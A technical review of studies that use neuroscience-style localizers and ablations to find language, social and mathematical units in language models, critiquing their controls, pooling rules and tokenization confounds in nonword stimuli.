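Random units are a weak control if the selected units differ from them in other ways, such as location. In a model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units, a random sample of 1,310 units includes about 41 from each block, or 1%. If the 1,310 selected units all lie in four blocks, silencing them removes 8% of each of those blocks, which may do more damage regardless of what the units do. This concern is realistic because when Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched inside the blocks, they found the units for subject–verb agreement mostly in the final layers.

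The effect of setting a unit to zero also depends on the size of its activation. The unit's value changes by 10 if its activation was 10, but by only 0.1 if it was 0.1. Transformers can have a few units with extremely large activations, and setting even one of these to zero may harm the model more than doing the same to hundreds of others.

A fairer control replaces each selected unit with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation size and variability but a t near zero. If silencing the selected units still does more damage, their location and activation size are unlikely to explain the difference. This comparison needs many random draws. With four draws in a single model, the best possible result is for the selected set to rank first out of five, which would happen by chance 20% of the time. With 99 draws, the chance of ranking first falls to 1%.

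AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that silencing language units harms language performance more than silencing other units does. To show that the damage is specific to a particular capability, researchers also need to test other capabilities.

### Social and mathematical localizers

Jamaa and colleagues applied the method to reasoning about other people's beliefs and to mathematics, but the units they selected did not pass the ablation test. They studied 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their social localizer contrasts 10 stories about a person who holds a false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph or similar record. Their mathematical localizer contrasts 100 additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that use numbers between 1 and 20.

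They silenced the top 1% of units and, as controls, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, repeating the random selection 15 times. They tested the models on three sets of social questions and three sets involving mathematics or visual reasoning. Silencing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls on any of the six sets. On MATH, a collection of 4,914 problems, silencing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than silencing either the top or the random ones. On all three social tests, silencing units from the mathematical localizer reduced accuracy more than silencing units from the social one.

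The bottom units in Jamaa and colleagues' ranking by signed t value have large negative values, meaning that they respond more strongly to the control. The ranking is therefore not evidence that these units are the least active or least involved, as the paper describes them. In the mathematical localizer, they respond most to easy arithmetic relative to hard arithmetic, so mathematics could plausibly depend on them. Units with a t near zero would make a more neutral comparison.

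The mathematical units could also have an advantage on social questions even if their localizer works as intended. It is modeled on a localizer for a human brain network that responds to many kinds of difficult task, so it might find units that help with difficult questions in general. That would not explain why the social units mattered no more than random ones.

The localizers may be flawed. With only ten stories per condition, units could easily be selected by chance. The photograph stories have no human characters, so units that respond to any mention of a person could be mistaken for social units. Larger numbers are also longer to write, so a unit that responds to length would appear to prefer hard arithmetic. Testing the units on new stories with people in both conditions, or on hard problems with small numbers, would show whether the localizers had selected the wrong units before ablation.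 Jamaa and colleagues also recommend broader sets of stimuli. Their results are strong evidence against trusting these two localizers, but they don't show that models lack specialised units for social or mathematical reasoning.

### Activity and influence

A unit can respond strongly without affecting the output. To find influential units, researchers can multiply each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's loss changes as the activation changes. Setting an activation a to zero changes the loss L by approximately

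−a × ∂L/∂a

If a unit has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.5, silencing it should raise the loss by about 1. If another unit has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0, silencing it should barely change the loss, even though it would rank first by activation.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches while looking for neurons specific to Chinese or English. They used 44 sentences in each language, 32 for selection and 12 for testing. With the gradient-based ranking, silencing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while silencing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they repeated the test on nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, the effect was significant for each language in seven. These counts suggest that the asymmetry disappears, although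 Wu and colleagues say that it flips.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest one reason for the original asymmetry. Silencing its Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.8 more than the loss on English, but silencing its English neurons also raised the loss on Chinese more, by 4.2. If Chinese is more fragile in this model, any damage will make the Chinese neurons look more specific and the English neurons less so. Adding the two specific effects, 8.8 and −4.2, cancels this fragility if it is the same in both tests, and leaves 4.6. Wu and colleagues found that this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence for language-specific neurons than either effect alone.

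The gradient-based ranking estimates the effect of ablating each unit, so a large effect after ablation partly confirms that the estimate was accurate. Ranking by activation involves no such estimate, so if silencing the units it selects damages the capability more than silencing matched controls does, that is separate evidence that the contrast identified units the network uses.

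## What text contrasts have found in language models

Researchers have tested the language localizer more thoroughly than any other text contrast. AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced the units it selects in ten models and measured how those units respond to word lists and jabberwocky. Later studies have applied the same four conditions (sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and nonwords) to a model whose units have positions in space, and have used them to compare models. The studies consistently find that networks respond differently to sentences than to nonwords, but their findings on word lists and jabberwocky are much less consistent.

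### Silencing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues used their 240 sentences and 240 nonword strings to select units, ranking the outputs of all the blocks together. They silenced between 0.125% and 1% of each model's units and tested the models on BLiMP, SyntaxGym and GLUE. SyntaxGym has 30 tests of syntax, and GLUE has eight tasks that need broader understanding, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. As a control, they silenced three random sets of the same number of units.

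The ten models scored 73.3% on average on undamaged text. The table shows how many points they lost, averaged over the models and the three collections.

| Units silenced | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

For the smallest sets, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation) of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is 46 units out of about 37,000. Silencing them cut accuracy on BLiMP from 81.1% to 56.3%, where guessing would give 50%, while silencing 46 random units made no difference. Silencing 163 language units in LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy much less, from 81.9% to 79.6%.

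At 1%, both Gemma models and LLaMA-2-13B scored between 49% and 52% on BLiMP, which is about chance. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the damaged Mistral the words "The quick brown fox" to continue, it mostly repeated "fool". When they removed the same number of random units instead, it finished the sentence in the usual way.

### Is the damage specific to language?

People with damage confined to the language areas often lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that their models show no such separation. A model without its language units cannot understand the input, so it fails every task posed in words. The ablations therefore show that the selected units are necessary for processing text, but not that they are specific to language.

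These units may not even serve language in particular. A unit that keeps the network's activations in a workable range would be necessary for every task. Silencing only 46 units can nearly destroy Gemma-2B's grammar, which is suspicious because silencing a few units with extremely large activations could have the same effect. The random sets in that model also suggest that a few units could account for much of the damage. Silencing a random 0.5% of units lowered its score by 0.8 points, but silencing 1% lowered it by 9.5. The jump is easier to explain if one of the three larger sets happened to include something critical than if every unit mattered a little. Comparisons with random units matched for layer and activation size would help to separate these explanations.

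AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the language units respond more to sentences than to arithmetic equations, C++ code or random characters with the same number of tokens, which is some evidence that the units are specialised. But a unit can respond weakly to code and still be essential for processing it. A better test would be to silence the units and measure how well the model predicts the next token of code or equations, a task that needs no instructions in English. The case for language units would be far stronger if the model still predicted code and equations well but became very poor at predicting English.

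Within GLUE, the damage lowered scores much more on two tasks, judging whether a sentence is acceptable and judging whether it is positive, than on two inference tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may depend on units that were not damaged. That is possible, but four of the ten models scored below 50% on GLUE before any damage, so their scores on some tasks may have had little room to fall.

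The researchers also used the units' activations to predict brain activity in people reading sentences. With 0.03% or 0.06% of a model's units, the language units predicted activity in the human language areas better than random units did in both datasets. With 0.5% or 1%, the difference was not significant in either dataset. A large random sample of units therefore seems to contain about as much of the relevant information as the language units do. But removing the language units harms the model far more than removing random units does, so how well units predict brain activity is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

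### The reasoning and social localizers

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the ablations with the mathematical and social localizers that Jamaa and colleagues later tested more widely. They silenced the top 1% of units in ten instruction-tuned models. The mathematical test was a multiple-choice version of MATH. The social test was ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which one character moves an object while another is either present or absent. The model has to work out where the other character thinks the object is.

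| Test | Chance | Intact | Localizer units silenced | Random units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| ToMi | 50% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

On average, the social units mattered no more than random ones, and the mathematical units mattered only slightly more. AlKhamissi and colleagues call the results mixed because the models varied a lot. They expected the mathematical units to matter most for hard problems and report this pattern in three models.

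The scores for those three models don't support that prediction very well. Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14.0 points on the easiest problems and only 4.6 on the hardest, and Gemma lost 4.4 and 3.3. LLaMA-2-13B comes closer, since it improved on the easiest problems and lost 5.5 points on the hardest, but its original average was only 29.4%, not far above chance. Ablating Phi's mathematical units did lower its score much more than ablating random ones, so those units may be important for mathematics but not especially for difficult mathematics.

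The social results look better in four models: LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral and Gemma. Silencing the social units lowered their accuracy on stories about a false belief by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units. Accuracy on stories about a true belief changed by less than 4 points. One would expect this pattern if the units represent what other people believe.

However, a model can produce the same pattern by always naming the object's real location, which is right when the character saw the move and wrong when they didn't. Young children who cannot yet reason about false beliefs make the same mistake, so the pattern could reflect a real loss of social reasoning, but general damage can also cause it. Removing Phi's social units lowered its accuracy on false beliefs from 50.7% to 17.8% and raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 86.4% to 98.5%. Removing random units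 had almost exactly the same effect. Jamaa and colleagues used more models and more tests and found no reliable advantage for social units over random ones, so the results from the four promising models may be partly due to luck.

### Do the units respond in the human order?

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the language units in all four conditions, using sentences and nonwords they had not used to select the units, so selection bias cannot explain the results. Averaged over ten models, the units responded most to sentences, less to word lists and jabberwocky, and least to nonword lists, much as the human language areas do. Random units showed a different pattern.

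The average doesn't show how individual units respond. Suppose half of the selected units respond only to word meaning, giving 10, 10, 3 and 3 for sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and nonword lists. The other half respond only to structure, giving 10, 3, 10 and 3. Their average is 10, 6.5, 6.5 and 3, which has the human order even though no single unit does. A model could therefore pass this test while processing meaning and structure in separate units. Calculating the meaning effect, the structure effect and their interaction for each unit would show whether any unit combines the two.

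Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, ran the four conditions on a different kind of model and did not get the human order. Units in an ordinary transformer have no location, whereas neurons with similar responses tend to lie close together in the brain. Rathi and colleagues gave each unit a random position on a 28 × 28 grid and trained the model to make neighbouring units behave alike. The penalty for each layer is

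spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists the correlations between the activations of pairs of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between the same pairs. If the closest units have the most similar activations, the correlation approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0. The researchers added a weighted version of this penalty to the usual loss for predicting the next token.

The resulting model, TopoLM, is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Rathi and colleagues located its language units with 160 sentences and 160 nonword strings, keeping every unit that passed a significance threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. The units formed clusters, most of which had similar response profiles, as the human language areas do. They responded more strongly to sentences than to jabberwocky or nonword lists, but not more strongly than to word lists.

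A model trained in the same way without the spatial penalty also failed to match the human data. Rathi and colleagues therefore attribute the mismatch to the transformer rather than to the spatial arrangement. That conclusion seems too broad, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found something close to the human pattern in ten transformers. But the result from Rathi and colleagues does show that transformers don't always produce the pattern. If sentences and word lists produce equal responses, the selected units may be responding mainly to real words and only a little to sentence structure.

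The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The models in the first study are larger, and all but one have more than a billion parameters. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the top units from the outputs of whole blocks, while Rathi and colleagues took every significant unit from inside the blocks and ignored the sign of the activations when averaging them. Running both procedures on the same models would show which of these differences matters.

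TopoLM does reproduce another finding from brain imaging. Some areas of the brain respond more strongly to verbs and others to nouns, at least for concrete words such as "knit" and "goose". Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when units with similar selectivity are scattered at random and near 1 when they lie together. It was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. The penalty makes some clustering almost inevitable, so the informative result is the difference between concrete and abstract words, which nobody trained the model to produce.

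The researchers also blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neurons. The blurred results need careful interpretation because blurring itself creates clusters. On a separate set of nouns and verbs, it raised Moran's I from 0.48 to 0.81 in TopoLM, but also from 0.11 to 0.60 in the model without a spatial penalty.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) arranged units in space by restricting which of them can interact inside the attention layers. It tested a 16-layer version of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, on eight contrasts, including one between 38 intact sentences and 38 scrambled ones. None of the eight used jabberwocky or nonwords, so the study can't show whether the human order appears. Rathi and colleagues later ran the sentence–nonword localizer on the same model and found clusters of language units, but that contrast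 covers only the two extremes.

In the scrambled sentence that Binhuraib and colleagues give as an example, a full stop follows the third word and "She" keeps its capital letter in the middle. A unit could therefore tell the conditions apart by punctuation alone.

Binhuraib and colleagues' results for finer grammatical contrasts are weak and hard to interpret. A classifier trained to tell whether a word like "themselves" matched its subject was right about 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to overfitting. This could happen, for example, if a test sentence had a nearly identical partner in the training data with the opposite label, which would lead the classifier to the wrong answer.

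### How similarly different models represent degraded text

Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without selecting units. They used representational similarity analysis, which calculates how different a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these differences between two models. A high correlation means that inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in the other.

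The table shows the average similarity when both models read the same text, with 750 items in each condition. Wu and Khosla took each model's activations from the penultimate layer and averaged them over all tokens.

| Text given to both models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Sentences with one word replaced by a pseudoword | about 0.48 |
| Word lists | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | 0.31 |

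Intact sentences gave the highest similarity, so 0.48 is a cautious estimate for them. On that estimate, sentence structure adds 0.48 − 0.38 = 0.10 when the words are real, but only 0.34 − 0.31 = 0.03 when they are invented. The interaction is therefore about 0.07, as large as the difference between word lists and nonword lists. Real words and sentence structure together seem to increase agreement between models by more than the sum of their separate effects. These figures are correlations, though, and equal differences between correlations need not correspond to equal differences in anything else.

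The similarity of 0.31 for nonword lists is surprisingly high for text that means nothing. Part of it may arise because Wu and Khosla replaced each word with the same pseudoword wherever it appeared, so two lists share a pseudoword whenever their source sentences shared a content word. Different models could therefore all represent these lists as similar just by matching strings of letters. Differences in list length could also contribute, since every model can detect them.

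In a separate experiment, one of the two models read altered text while the other read the original. A language model generated the sentences, which were 18 to 35 words long.

| Text given to the second model | Similarity to the first model |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |

The 0.21 here is not comparable with the 0.38 for word lists above, because two models can represent word lists similarly even if both represent them quite differently from sentences. The second experiment measures how far scrambling moves one model's representation from another model's representation of the original, which is closer to measuring what the scrambling destroyed.

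The last two rows are almost equal, so function words seem to contribute little once the word order is gone. This reduces the concern that the earlier word lists also lack function words, but doesn't remove it, because function words may contribute more when they are in the right places.

Despite the fall from 0.47 to 0.22, a shared representation of sentence structure may not be why models agree. In another test, Wu and Khosla gave one model a sentence like "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Reversing who did what hardly reduced the similarity, but changing "nobody" to "a person", which reverses the truth of the statement, reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18 in a set of similar pairs.

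Averaging over tokens may hide the reversal, since both sentences contain the same words and most of the same phrases. Scrambling also breaks up the phrases and makes the text much less familiar. The large fall therefore shows that the models' agreement depends on word order in some way, but it doesn't show that agreement depends on grammatical roles.

The effect of scrambling also grows with depth. In the first layer, scrambled sentences match the originals almost as well as intact sentences do, and better than paraphrases. Early layers seem to represent which words are present more than what they mean together. In deeper layers, paraphrases become more similar to the originals and scrambled sentences less similar, so that paraphrases become the closer match.

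Across the four main conditions, models agreed most about intact sentences at every depth, and the advantage over degraded text was larger in later layers than in the first. Intact sentences did not have this advantage in the earliest layers on another team's human-made stimuli, where the three degraded conditions differed less from one another. In those layers, models agreed about nonword lists at least as much as about sentences. Early-layer agreement on nonwords probably reflects spelling and repeated strings, so an early-layer difference between conditions is weak evidence of language processing.

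### Earlier tests on LSTMs and probes

In 2020, Hashemzadeh and colleagues gave an LSTM Dutch sentences, word lists and jabberwocky, and compared its activations with brain activity in people who had received the same text. They found a significant relationship even for some of the degraded text, although the LSTM had learned from mostly intact language and could have responded to nonsense very differently from people. This doesn't show that the LSTM processed the nonsense as people do, because the relationship can come from simple properties that affect both activations and brain activity, such as which words appear.

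A year later, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell ran their jabberwocky test on probes, small models trained to recover information from another model's activations. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences to identify which words are grammatically connected, then tested them on jabberwocky. The share of connections that one kind recovered was an average of 15.4 percentage points lower on jabberwocky than on ordinary sentences. With BERT's activations, one probe's lead over simple baselines shrank by 53%.

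In most cases the probes still beat the baselines, so they had found some grammar that doesn't depend on word meaning. The probes' decline on jabberwocky sentences is harder to explain. They may have learned that dogs usually chase and cats usually get chased, which would help them connect real words without any grammar. Or BERT may represent the grammar of a jabberwocky sentence less clearly than that of an ordinary one. Training a probe on jabberwocky would help distinguish these explanations, because the probe could not rely on familiar meanings. If it performed well, BERT's activations would have to contain the grammar of those sentences.

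Localizers avoid one of these problems because they compare the units' responses directly, without training a probe, so a difference cannot come from what a probe has learned. The other problem remains, since a weak response to jabberwocky may mean that the unit depends on real words or that the network processed the sentence poorly from the start.

### Which studies tested the intermediate steps

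| Study | Conditions | What the researchers measured | Intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | Sentences, word lists, jabberwocky | Relationship to brain activity | Significant for some degraded text |
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell | Sentences, jabberwocky | Accuracy of probes | Lower for jabberwocky |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | All four | Responses of language units | Similar to the human order |
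| Rathi and colleagues | All four | Responses of language units | Sentences no higher than word lists |
| Binhuraib and colleagues | Intact and scrambled sentences | Preferences of individual units | Not tested |
| Wu and Khosla | All four, plus single-word replacements | Similarity between models | Word lists highest, then jabberwocky, then nonword lists |

Three studies used all four conditions, but only two measured how strongly units respond. Wu and Khosla's results can't show which of those two is right, because models can agree about inputs that evoke weak responses as well as inputs that evoke strong ones.

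AlKhamissi and colleagues used the sentence–nonword contrast, which combines meaning and structure, to choose which units to silence, so their ablations cannot show whether a model uses different units for words and for grammar. Researchers could test this by selecting one set of units that prefers word lists to nonword lists and another that prefers jabberwocky to nonword lists, then silencing each set separately. If the sets have different functions, silencing the first should impair knowledge of word meanings more than silencing the second does, and the reverse should hold for grammatical agreement.

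## How tokenization changes nonword controls

A nonword list is meant to differ from a sentence in meaning and structure but match it in length. The lengths match for a person who sees twelve strings one at a time, but a language model processes tokens, and twelve nonwords usually split into many more tokens than twelve words do.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Many language models split text with byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of compressing data. Before training a model, its developers run the procedure on a large sample of text:

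1. Start with a vocabulary of single characters, or of bytes, the small units in which computers store text.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs inside words.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "dog" ten times, "dot" four times and "fog" three times. The pair d + o occurs 14 times and o + g 13 times, so the first merge creates "do". The most frequent pair is then do + g, which occurs ten times, so the second merge creates "dog". If the vocabulary is now full, "dog" is one token, "dot" is do + t, and "fog" is f + o + g. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so the pseudoword "dof" becomes do + f.

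A common word usually ends up as one token because its letters occur together so often. Almost nobody writes a given pseudoword, so no merge joins the whole string, and the tokenizer splits it into pieces of real words. Frequency alone determines where the tokenizer splits a string. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, point out that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "glass" whole but splits "glitter" into gl + itter and "glisten" into g + listen.

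### One sentence and its nonword control

AlKhamissi and colleagues show a sentence and a nonword list from their localizer. The splits below are invented for illustration, and any real tokenizer would split the strings somewhat differently.

| Stimulus | Illustrative split | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | to, the, directors, the, problem, appeared, a, matter, of, intr + igue, or, diplomacy | 12 | 13 |
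| Nonword list | ot, m + omp, vo, det + ler + ence, fro + t, m + ogs, el + ib + once, pol + ved, ro, op, um + mos + ite, com + bl + ision | 12 | 24 |

The sentence averages about 1.1 tokens per word, and the nonword list averages 2 tokens per nonword. At 2.5 tokens per nonword, the list would have 30 tokens in total. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the average number of tokens per word the fragmentation rate, which is worth reporting for every condition.

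An individual nonword can have fewer tokens than a real word. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compares words with nonwords derived from them. More often the nonword had more tokens, but it was not rare for the word to have more.

### What else changes with the number of tokens

The last token is the 13th in the sentence and the 24th in the nonword list. Transformers have information about position, so a unit whose activation falls steadily with position would appear to respond more strongly to sentences. The pieces of nonwords also tend to be rarer than tokens such as "the" and "of", so the model has had less training on them.

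Some pieces are real words, such as "once" in "elibonce", so a list meant to be meaningless can contain real words. Chen and colleagues describe research by David Haslett that found models overrate the similarity of items that share a token, even when that token is not a meaningful part of either. The models also missed similarities that the tokenizer hid. For example, they rated the French verbs "entrons" and "portons" as dissimilar, although both end in -ons, because the tokenizer had made the ending of "entrons" part of the token "rons".

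Tokenization could also cause a problem in jabberwocky by hiding word endings. If a tokenizer splits "twuped" into "tw" and "uped", no token corresponds to the past-tense ending "-ed". The model may still have learned to associate "uped" with verb endings, but the ending is less obvious in the tokens than in the written word.

Models also have to combine the pieces of a split word, which researchers call detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced it in Llama2-7B to two stages in layer 1. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The feed-forward part of the layer then combines that signal with the last piece's representation.

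*From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that when a tokenizer splits a word, the last piece comes to represent the whole word. The paper matched 93.2% of split words to the right word in at least one layer, though that is a generous standard. It also matched about 40% of corrupted words to their originals, so a pseudoword such as "detlerence" might activate some of the model's knowledge of "deterrence".

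A contrast between sentences and nonwords could select units that combine word pieces (detokenization), or units that detect whether the pieces formed a known word. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from early activations whether detokenization had succeeded. It scored 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the early layers contain this information. Units that carry it are involved in reading, but they need not respond to grammar or sentence meaning.

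### Which comparisons the problem affects

Shuffling whole words hardly changes their tokens, so a sentence has about as many tokens as its word list, and jabberwocky has about as many as its nonword list. Small differences can arise because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to its first token, so a word can split differently when it comes first. Differences in tokenization between words and nonwords have little effect on the two comparisons that measure structure, S − W and J − N, as long as the lists keep their function words. They fully affect the two that measure word meaning, S − J and W − N.

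Suppose a unit's response is 30 minus the number of tokens. With 13 tokens in the sentence and word list and 24 in the other two conditions, its response is 17 for the first two and 6 for the others. Its meaning effect is 11 and its structure effect is 0, as if it responded to word meaning but not to grammar.

TopoLM's language units had a similar profile, responding no more strongly to sentences than to word lists. Splitting could have contributed to that result, although a real response to word meaning would produce the same result. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a stronger response to sentences than to word lists, which the number of tokens can't easily explain.

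The comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* largely avoids the problem too, because its grammatical and ungrammatical sentences usually have nearly the same tokens.

### The localizer's twelve-token limit

AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the number of words and, according to their appendix, also cut every stimulus off after 12 tokens. Twelve separate words make at least 12 tokens, so both conditions should have the same number of tokens, and the last token should always be in the same position. This is an effective way to control for length.

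However, the model now reads fewer nonwords than words. In the illustrative split, the sentence stops at "or", one word before the end, and the nonword list stops at "el", partway through the seventh nonword. Because the localizer reads the last token, it would compare a whole word near the end of a sentence with a fragment of a nonword.

If nonwords average two tokens, half of their tokens end a nonword, so about half of the nonword lists should stop partway through a nonword. By contrast, if words in sentences average 1.1 tokens, about 91% of the tokens end a word. A unit that responds only to completed words could therefore qualify as a language unit.

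Researchers who reuse the method can easily overlook this limit. The documentation in a public copy of the code that AlKhamissi and colleagues released lists ten options. One switches from reading the last token to averaging over all tokens, but none changes the number of tokens.

No published study appears to have measured how much token splitting changes the units that a language localizer selects. Researchers could find out by running the localizer on one model with the 12-token limit, without it, and with each stimulus cut at the end of a whole word. If the three versions selected mostly the same units, splitting would be a minor concern.

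### How pooling changes the result

The table applies four pooling rules to the illustrative sentence and nonword list. None of the three invented units responds to meaning or grammar. Each cell gives the value for the sentence first and the nonword list second.

| Unit's activation | Last token | Last token with a 12-token limit | Average over tokens | Average within words, then over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
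| The token's position | 13 / 24 | 12 / 12 | 7.0 / 12.5 | 6.7 / 11.6 |
| 1 at the end of a word, otherwise 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.92 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.61 |
| 100 at the first token, otherwise 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7.7 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 8.3 |

The last row is realistic because in many transformers a few units have extremely large activations at the first token. Averaging over tokens divides this value by 13 for the sentence and by 24 for the list, so the unit appears to prefer sentences.

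*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) distinguishes the units a model inherits from its tokenizer from the regions over which a researcher combines them. These regions can be words, even though the model reads tokens. Averaging within words gives each word equal weight, however many tokens it has, and removes the false preference in the last row.

It does not remove the difference in the middle row, because the early pieces of a nonword still lower its average. Averaging the values from only the last piece of each word would give 1 in both conditions. Position still differs, at 6.8 for the sentence and 12.1 for the list, so no pooling rule in this example removes every difference.

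Without a limit, the last-token rule has another weakness. The nonword list ends in "ision", a common word ending, while the sentence ends in the noun "diplomacy". If many nonwords have familiar endings, a unit that responds to suffixes will respond differently to nonword lists and sentences.

### Stimuli in capital letters

Researchers often show people the localizer in capitals. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) gives "REDENTION ZOOD CRE" as the start of one nonword sequence. Capitals make little difference to a human reader, but byte-pair encoding treats "chased" and "CHASED" as different strings. The capitalized form is much rarer, so a tokenizer might split it into CH + ASED.

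Capitals can narrow the gap in token count between real words and nonwords by breaking up the real words as well. This doesn't improve the control, because the sentences become less like the model's training text. A 12-token limit also cuts off more of their words. Some tokenizers convert everything to lower case first, which avoids the problem.

AlKhamissi and colleagues print examples of their localizer in both capitals and lower case, so anyone repeating the experiment should state which they used and preferably try both. Lower case is the better default for a model, although the stimuli then don't look exactly as they did to people in the scanner.

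### Do models find meaning in the pieces?

Chen and colleagues tested whether models interpret pseudowords as people do, using two experiments in Italian with 60 native speakers and 50 trials each. In the first, people saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. The researchers gave the same choices to five language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva, a model trained mainly on Italian and English.

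They also used fastText, an older method that represents a string by all of its overlapping letter sequences, so it doesn't depend on a single way of splitting a pseudoword. The table shows how often each method agreed with an individual person, where guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover five models with two prompts each.

| Choice | Language models | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Between two pseudowords | 48.5–58.8% | 66.3% |
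| Between two real words | 44.3–59.7% | 58.1% |

When the models chose between two pseudowords, only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt, using Minerva, scored significantly above chance, compared with five when they chose between two real words. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization may hide the relevant letter patterns. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into mes + etta, which isolates a real Italian diminutive ending, but it splits "silargloipe" into sil + arg + lo + ipe, none of which is a useful unit.

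This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The analysis did not include how many tokens each pseudoword had or whether a meaningful part survived the split. Limited training on Italian could also explain the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and would fit Minerva's success in the first experiment. The comparison also favours fastText somewhat, because the researchers who designed the items used it to decide which options were related.

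The models' answers were also unstable. They gave the same answer in all three runs for only 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. This is mildly reassuring for nonword controls, since the pieces don't seem to have a strong or consistent meaning for these models. But a unit could respond to the pieces even if the model makes little use of them when answering a question.

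### Controls that match the tokens

One remedy is to choose pseudowords with the same number of tokens as the words they replace, but this is hard for ordinary sentences. Most of their words are single tokens, and a string normally becomes a token only by being common. The few single-token strings that aren't words tend to be fragments such as "ence". Researchers could instead write sentences with longer, rarer words that split into two or three tokens, but such sentences are less natural. Researchers would also need a separate set for each tokenizer, so they could no longer run identical stimuli on every model.

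*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies how models choose between "a" and "an". It skips the tokenizer and replaces a token's usual vector, or list of numbers, with an invented one, which in effect creates a one-token nonword. In Llama 3.2, the invented vectors lay about as far from the centre of the real ones as real tokens do (1.114 against 1.111), but they were much less similar to their nearest vocabulary item (0.226 on average, against 0.684 for real tokens). They also have no spelling to compare with that of a word.

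Shuffling the tokens of a sentence instead of its words keeps exactly the same tokens. But in the example sentence, 11 of the 13 tokens are whole words, so the result is little more than a word list.

Researchers can also keep the text the same and split the real words into more tokens, such as "directors" into direct + ors, until the sentence has 24 tokens. If a unit's preference for sentences disappears, that preference probably depended on splitting. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on words split in unusual ways. The base and instruction-tuned versions both repeated over 90% of the words, but neither could distinguish them from misspelled words better than chance. A weaker response to finely split sentences could therefore come from apparent misspelling as well as from the number of tokens. Splitting real words is still probably the best available check for an existing localizer,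 because the words and their order stay the same.

Another option is to avoid pseudowords. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) makes jabberwocky from randomly chosen real words, as in "She traded her the epicenter", partly to avoid unfamiliar tokens. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles content words among positions with the same detailed grammatical label, so a plural noun replaces a plural noun. Shuffling keeps the tokens the same across the whole set, but each word keeps its own meaning, so the control removes only the combined meaning. Rare real words, such as "quoin" or "firkin", would split more like pseudowords, but a large model may have learned their meanings.

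Statistical correction is cheaper because it needs no new stimuli. Researchers can fit each unit's responses with

response = a + b × condition + c × number of tokens

where condition is 1 for sentences and 0 for nonword lists, and b is the preference that remains after allowing for length. This works only if some sentences and nonword lists have similar numbers of tokens. In the illustrative list, the number of tokens per nonword has a standard deviation of about 0.8. If nonwords vary independently, lists of twelve have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a list as short as the sentence would be almost four standard deviations below average. With practically no overlap, the correction depends on assuming that the effect of length is a straight line. After a 12-token limit, the number of tokens no longer varies at all, and researchers would have to use the number of completed words instead.

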